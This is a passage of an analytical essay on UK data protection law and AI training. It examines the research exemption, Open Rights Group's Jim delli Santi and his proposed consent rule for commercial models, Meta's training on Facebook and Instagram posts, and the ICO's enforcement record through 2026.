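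The research must also not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress to "a data subject". The ICO gives loss of confidentiality and damage to reputation as examples of damage. Language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a private message about somebody's illness or debts could reappear in an answer to a stranger.

The size of the project matters a lot if "a data subject" means any one of the users. Suppose each user has an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. With ten million users, the expected number of victims is ten, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%. A court might instead consider the risk to each person, and the project would then easily pass. But the literal reading is still possible, and it would give the network a strong reason to remove private messages and test the model for leaks.

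The ban on decisions about particular people is easier to satisfy, because training a general model does not involve deciding anything about the people who wrote the posts. But the network could not use the findings to offer those people individualised services, such as a chatbot that adapts to each user on the basis of the research. The network must also minimise the data, for example by pseudonymising it.

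The network also needs an Article 9 condition for any special category data in the posts. If it uses the research condition, it has to show a public interest. It might argue instead that users manifestly made the information public themselves, but this would not cover private messages or a public post about a friend's cancer.

Then the network has to decide whether to tell its users. It has ten million of them and some of the posts may be fifteen years old, so two of the factors in section 77 count against having to tell them. However, the ICO's draft says that organisations should weigh the effort against the potential impact on people. A network that emails its users every week about new features would struggle to show that one more email is disproportionate. It has a better case for not contacting people whose accounts are closed and whose email addresses no longer work.

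The exemption covers reuse for research "and only for" research, which is a further obstacle for the network. If it trains a single model both to write a paper and to sell subscriptions, it is reusing the posts for both purposes and loses the exemption. The network would presumably reply that the research ends when training ends, and that selling the model is a separate activity. That argument is more convincing if the finished model contains no personal data. If the model can reproduce users' posts, the company may still be processing their data whenever somebody uses the product.

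Even if the exemption applies, Article 13(7) requires the network to make the information public, though the ICO's draft says only that it "should" do so.

Finally, the network needs a lawful basis, which will normally be legitimate interests. In its draft, the ICO says that research with appropriate safeguards, including all ethical standards and regulatory requirements, "effectively addresses" the issues in a legitimate interests assessment, so a separate assessment is generally unnecessary. This seems too generous, because the Act does not exempt research from the balancing test, and a project can follow its field's ethical standards and still be something most users would never have expected.

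So the network could probably use the research route for a well-defined experiment on a limited set of posts. If it trained a commercial model on all the posts, it would probably fail the necessity test, and it would have little excuse for not telling its current users.

### Who would check

Nobody has to approve the project in advance. The network decides for itself whether its work is scientific, whether it needs all the posts and whether telling people would take too much effort. Ethics committee approval is useful evidence under the ICO's draft, but the Act requires it only for medical research that leads to decisions about the people studied. The network must document its reasons for relying on an exemption and show them to the regulator on request.

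That regulator is now the Information Commission, which took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, as the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). It keeps the ICO's powers, but delli Santi doubts that it will use them enough. In his briefing for MPs, he cites a freedom of information response showing that the ICO took "regulatory action" on one of the 25,582 data protection complaints it received in 2024. The figure may make the ICO look more passive than it was, since a regulator can settle many complaints without formal action. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reported in June that other critics were threatening the ICO with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of complaints.

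Users can complain, go to court or object to the research, but only if they find out about it. Objecting may not achieve much, because the ICO, in its draft, expects an organisation's interest in compliant research to prevail in most cases. If the network does not tell its users directly, they will have to rely on a journalist, a rival or a group like ORG to read the notice on its website and ask whether the project is really research.

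## Training commercial AI without consent

Even companies whose training counts as research will normally have to rely on ordinary legitimate interests as their legal basis. In February 2025, delli Santi asked MPs to stop developers of commercial AI models from using that basis.

### Why he wants consent

In his evidence to the Commons committee, delli Santi says that several AI companies rely on legitimate interests to avoid asking people for consent. This is lawful only if they pass the balancing test, and he thinks they fail it. The greater the effect on people's rights, the stronger the interest has to be, and he considers a purely commercial interest too weak to justify something as risky as developing an AI model.

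Delli Santi (2024), in *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, had already given fuller reasons for objecting to training without consent. He argues that companies profit from an experimental and unsafe technology while their users bear its risks, and that the public can't be expected to monitor every bank, dating app and delivery service that might start training on their data. He also argues that people will happily agree to help build good products, so he takes companies' reluctance to ask as evidence that they don't believe their own claims.

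The point about keeping watch is the best of these. Opting out takes a user a few minutes, but somebody with forty online accounts would have to find forty opt-outs and know that the training was happening.

The last point is much weaker, because a low rate of consent would not show that the product was worthless. One person's posts make almost no difference to a model, and a user who refuses gets the same chatbot as one who agrees, so even people who like the product have little reason to say yes. Many will not read the question.

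Delli Santi also rejects the argument that training without consent helps the economy. He compares it to the use of copyrighted work without permission, which he says moves wealth from artists to large technology companies. He argues that training on personal data would also move wealth to these companies, "without putting a single pound in our pockets". He may well be right about who gets most of the money, but the economy can grow even if the gains are badly shared. People who use a free chatbot also benefit from it.

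Delli Santi argues that free use of personal data favours companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which own large platforms, over newcomers that have to buy data. But a consent rule could also favour the large companies. Meta can ask every user for consent the next time they open its app, whereas a start-up that trains on web pages has no comparable way to reach the people whose data it uses.

### The proposed Article 6(3)

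His amendment would have added a paragraph to Article 6 of the UK GDPR. Under it, nobody could have relied on legitimate interests to develop an AI model unless they released its components free of charge for anyone to use, study, modify and share. The components include the datasets, the code and the parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The amendment numbered the new paragraph 3, but Article 6 already has a paragraph 3 on another subject.

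If the social network trains a chatbot on its users' posts and keeps the model closed, it cannot rely on legitimate interests and in practice has to ask for consent, as delli Santi intended.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters but not the posts used to train it still cannot use legitimate interests. This would apply to most "open-weight" models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters but rarely release the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open-source software, adopted a less strict definition for AI in October 2024. It requires detailed information about the training data, but not always the data itself.

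If the network releases everything, it can rely on legitimate interests as long as it passes the balancing test. But it would have to let anybody download and share its users' posts, which intrudes on them far more than the training does and would probably make it fail the test. Removing names would not help much, because posts often reveal who wrote them. The exception is therefore only realistic for models trained on text that is already public, and even then the dataset would preserve things that people had since deleted.

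Delli Santi told MPs that developers could still use legitimate interests for "open source and non-commercial AI development and research". The wording does not achieve this, because it has no exception for non-commercial work. A charity that trained a model to spot signs of sepsis in patient records and gave it away to hospitals would have to publish the records or find another lawful basis. A university might be able to rely on its public task instead, but a charity usually can't. A company that released everything could still rely on legitimate interests, however much money it made.

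The amendment also does not define "Artificial Intelligence models", so it could cover spam filters and fraud detectors. Publishing those would help spammers and fraudsters. The crime condition on the list of recognised legitimate interests might have let the network train its scam detector without consent, but delli Santi also wanted MPs to remove the list. If MPs had accepted both proposals, the network might have needed scammers' consent to train the detector on their messages.

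A ban covering only models that a company sells or builds into a commercial product, with an exception for security, would have been closer to his stated aim. The Act contains neither version.

### Meta's pause and restart

Much of this argument draws on Meta's plan to train generative AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta relied on legitimate interests and was due to start on 26 June 2024. After noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained to regulators in the EU, Meta paused the plan there and in the UK. The ICO (2024) said that Meta had paused in response to the ICO's request, while ORG credited noyb's complaints and the Irish regulator. Both accounts can be true, since Meta was under pressure from the ICO as well as from noyb and the Irish regulator.

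The pause did not bind Meta, so ORG complained to the ICO on 16 July on behalf of five named people, including delli Santi. Open Rights Group (2024) asked for an investigation, an immediate order to stop, and a ban on using personal data for undefined AI technology without opt-in consent. It accused Meta of steering people away from the opt-out with a misleading email and a form that required irrelevant information.

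Its strongest argument was that "artificial intelligence technology" is a means and not a purpose. Meta's wording could cover a photo filter, a credit-ranking system or a military drone, and a balancing test is impossible if nobody knows the purpose being weighed.

On 13 September Meta announced that it would go ahead with AI training in the UK, using adults' public posts. The ICO (2024) noted that Meta had made it simpler to object and given people longer to do so, and the ICO promised to monitor what happened. Twelve days later O'Callaghan (2024), the ICO's head of public affairs, replied to ORG that the ICO had "taken note" of its complaint and was confident in its own approach. He offered a meeting and added that the ICO had not given the training regulatory approval.

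In Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users*, delli Santi accused the ICO of ignoring the complaint. That is a little unfair, because the ICO had already obtained changes on one of the issues ORG raised, the difficulty of objecting. But its letter replying to the 42-page legal complaint did not answer the main question, whether Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

Delli Santi thinks the ICO benefits from staying silent. Meta has nothing to appeal against if the ICO takes no action, and by not giving approval the ICO avoids formally departing from the EU's reading of the same rules. He cannot prove that this is the ICO's motive, but the letter is consistent with it.

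He also told MPs that pictures of children on their parents' profiles could end up in the model. Restricting training to adults' accounts does not prevent this, because those accounts can include parents' public photos of their children.

### One action from 25,582 complaints

Delli Santi sees the Meta case as typical, and his evidence is the figure of one "regulatory action" from 25,582 complaints in 2024. Victims, he told MPs, have a greater chance of winning the lottery than of finding meaningful redress. (This is true of the small prizes but not of the jackpot.)

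The figure of 25,582 comes from a disclosure whose log entry, ICO's *IC-353505-C3D8* (2025), describes it as covering the outcomes of complaints received in 2024. It cannot cover all of them, because a minister told the Lords that the ICO had received 41,271 that year, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection* (2025). The figure is most likely the number of those complaints that the ICO had closed. That would leave 15,689 unresolved, which is close to the 15,810 open complaints in the ICO's annual report for 2024/25.

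The figure also leaves out some of the ICO's actions. The ICO publishes separate data on complaints and investigations, as Bristows' *The ICO's complaints and concerns data sets* explains. A fine that follows an investigation may therefore not appear as the outcome of a complaint. In 2024 the ICO issued two fines under the UK GDPR, totalling £757,500, and 13 under the separate rules on electronic marketing. The minister said that the ICO often gives organisations advice instead, and that this leads to "significant improvements".

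So one in 25,582 is a poor measure of enforcement as a whole, but better measures also reflect poorly on the ICO. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, found that UK GDPR investigations fell from 285 to 43 in a year and reprimands from 31 to nine. The ICO issued no enforcement notices, which are binding orders to comply. It issued two fines, compared with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain. It also failed to respond to 70% of complainants within the expected three months, up from about 15%.

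Erdos, a law professor at Cambridge, does not accept that the ICO lacks resources, since it has about 1,000 staff. He mainly blames its internal culture and a commissioner who publicly doubted the value of fines. Open Rights Group's *ICO Alternative Annual Report* (2024), which delli Santi co-wrote, also describes a culture of caution, which it attributes partly to defeats in court and to the ICO's vague duty to consider economic growth.

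Complaints to the ICO keep rising, and the ICO (2025) expected between 45,000 and 55,000 in 2025/26. Since February 2026 it has sorted them by criteria such as the level of harm, the number of people significantly affected and its own priorities. It records some "for information purposes only" (ICO, *Data protection framework*). A complaint about AI training on 50 million people's posts should meet the criteria on numbers and priorities, but it could fall short on harm because the harm to any one user is usually small or hard to see.

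Delli Santi wanted complainants to be able to ask the Information Tribunal to review the substance of the ICO's response. Companies can already appeal to the tribunal on the merits of a fine, but complainants can only challenge the ICO's procedure there. Delli Santi's proposal might have done more for the Meta complainants than Article 6(3), whose flat ban would have been simpler to apply than a balancing test but would still have relied on the ICO to enforce it.

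### What regulators and courts accept

The ICO disagrees with delli Santi about what the law allows. It concludes in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* that legitimate interests is the "sole available lawful basis" for training generative AI on personal data scraped from the web, given current practices. Developers still have to pass the three-part test. The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that they also have to show why they could not get the data another way, for example by licensing it from publishers.

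This conclusion covers scraped data, so it does not settle whether a social network may use its own users' posts without asking them.

EU law has moved in the same direction as the ICO. In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, including a gambling company. It held that a commercial interest can be a legitimate interest, provided it is lawful. This undermines the claim, made in a heading of ORG's complaint, that making money is not itself a legitimate interest. The ruling is less damaging to delli Santi's later argument that a commercial interest carries too little weight.

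The judgment even supports his argument on necessity, because the court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. Meta could also have asked its users. In 2023 the same court had held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent. UK courts may take these rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, published an opinion on AI models. It accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interests, but only after a case-by-case assessment that includes whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. Two months later delli Santi said his amendment would "clarify" Article 6(1)(f), the legitimate interests provision. But by then, its blanket ban on using that provision for commercial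 models would plainly have changed the law.

The contrast he drew between Britain and Europe did not last either. He was right in February 2025 that Meta's training was on hold in the EU and that the social media platform X had agreed to suspend the use of EU users' data for its own model. But Meta revived its EU plans that spring. Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025) reported that noyb had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May and that Meta insisted it was "fully compliant".

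Nine days after the letter, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's application for an injunction. It found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive alternative would be equally effective, and that the balancing test favoured Meta. The training involved public posts, and users could object. Meta began the training on 27 May. The ruling came in urgent proceedings, so it carries less weight than a full judgment, but it directly contradicts delli Santi's position on almost the same facts.

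The European Commission went further in November 2025 with its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It proposed amending the GDPR to state that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, unless people's interests override theirs or another law requires consent. Developers would have to give people an unconditional right to object, which would address delli Santi's complaint that a company can override an objection. The proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council approve it.

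### Asking the web for permission

Consent is hardest to obtain for scraped data. A developer that copies an old forum sees usernames, most without an email address. The person who wrote a post may have died, or may have been writing about her sister, whose consent she cannot give. People who agree can withdraw their consent at any time, and a developer cannot easily remove one person's posts from a trained model.

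Article 6(3) would therefore have come close to banning closed commercial models trained on the open web, since almost any large scrape contains personal data. One could defend that result, but delli Santi does not discuss it in his evidence. He writes as though companies could ask people for consent but prefer not to.

Meta could ask its users for consent, since it has an account for each of them and managed to notify them about the opt-out. Asking would give it less data and a sample skewed towards people who click "yes", which would presumably make the model somewhat worse. But that is a much smaller obstacle than the one facing someone who scrapes forums.

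Relying on legitimate interests to use scraped data raises a similar problem, because a developer that cannot find people to ask for their consent also cannot tell them about their right to object. The ICO responds that developers must be more transparent, but a notice on an AI company's website will not reach many people who have never heard of the company.

### Guidance and enforcement in 2026

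By 2026 the ICO was writing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. In its January letter to the government on growth, the ICO (2026) said the code would make the UK "the destination of choice for AI developers" who want to test ideas before entering the European market. The letter is strong evidence for delli Santi's complaint that the regulator promotes the industry it supervises, but clear rules also attract developers, and they need not be lax.

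Courts must take statutory codes into account where they are relevant, so if the code repeats the ICO's position on legitimate interests, that position will be harder to overturn.

In March, the ICO's *AI and biometrics strategy update* (2026) reported that the regulator was also engaging directly with 11 major developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots. The ICO promised further policy positions "in the coming months" and had commissioned research into the harms of training. Its May plan for AI innovation, ICO (2026), also promised guidance on AI agents. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's new statutory duty to produce an AI code of practice* (2026) advised companies that foundation models were one of three areas where the regulator was more likely to investigate without waiting for complaints.

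Delli Santi has meanwhile focused on how the ICO uses its discretion. In *Response to the ICO Call for Views on Enforcement Procedural Guidance*, Delli Santi (2025) objects to a draft policy of accepting a company's assurances instead of opening an investigation. (The cover date of January 2025 is probably a year too early, because the submission refers to the Act.) He would allow this only with evidence that the infringement has stopped and is unlikely to recur. Under that rule, Meta's easier opt-out would not have been enough to avoid an investigation if training without consent was itself the infringement.

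In *Give a bit, they'll take a megabyte*, a post for Data Protection Day on 28 January 2026, delli Santi (2026) argues that people in the UK have weaker data rights than a year earlier. His examples are automated decisions, disclosure to public authorities and police access to records. He also attacks the ICO for supporting Meta's "consent or pay" policy, which he calls "a glorified extortion scheme". Under the policy, users either agree to the use of their data for advertising or pay a subscription. The post does not return to AI training.

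That policy shows a gap in his amendment. If Parliament had required consent for commercial AI training, Meta could have made the same offer, and Article 6(3) would not have prevented it. The outcome would have depended on whether the ICO regarded such consent as freely given.
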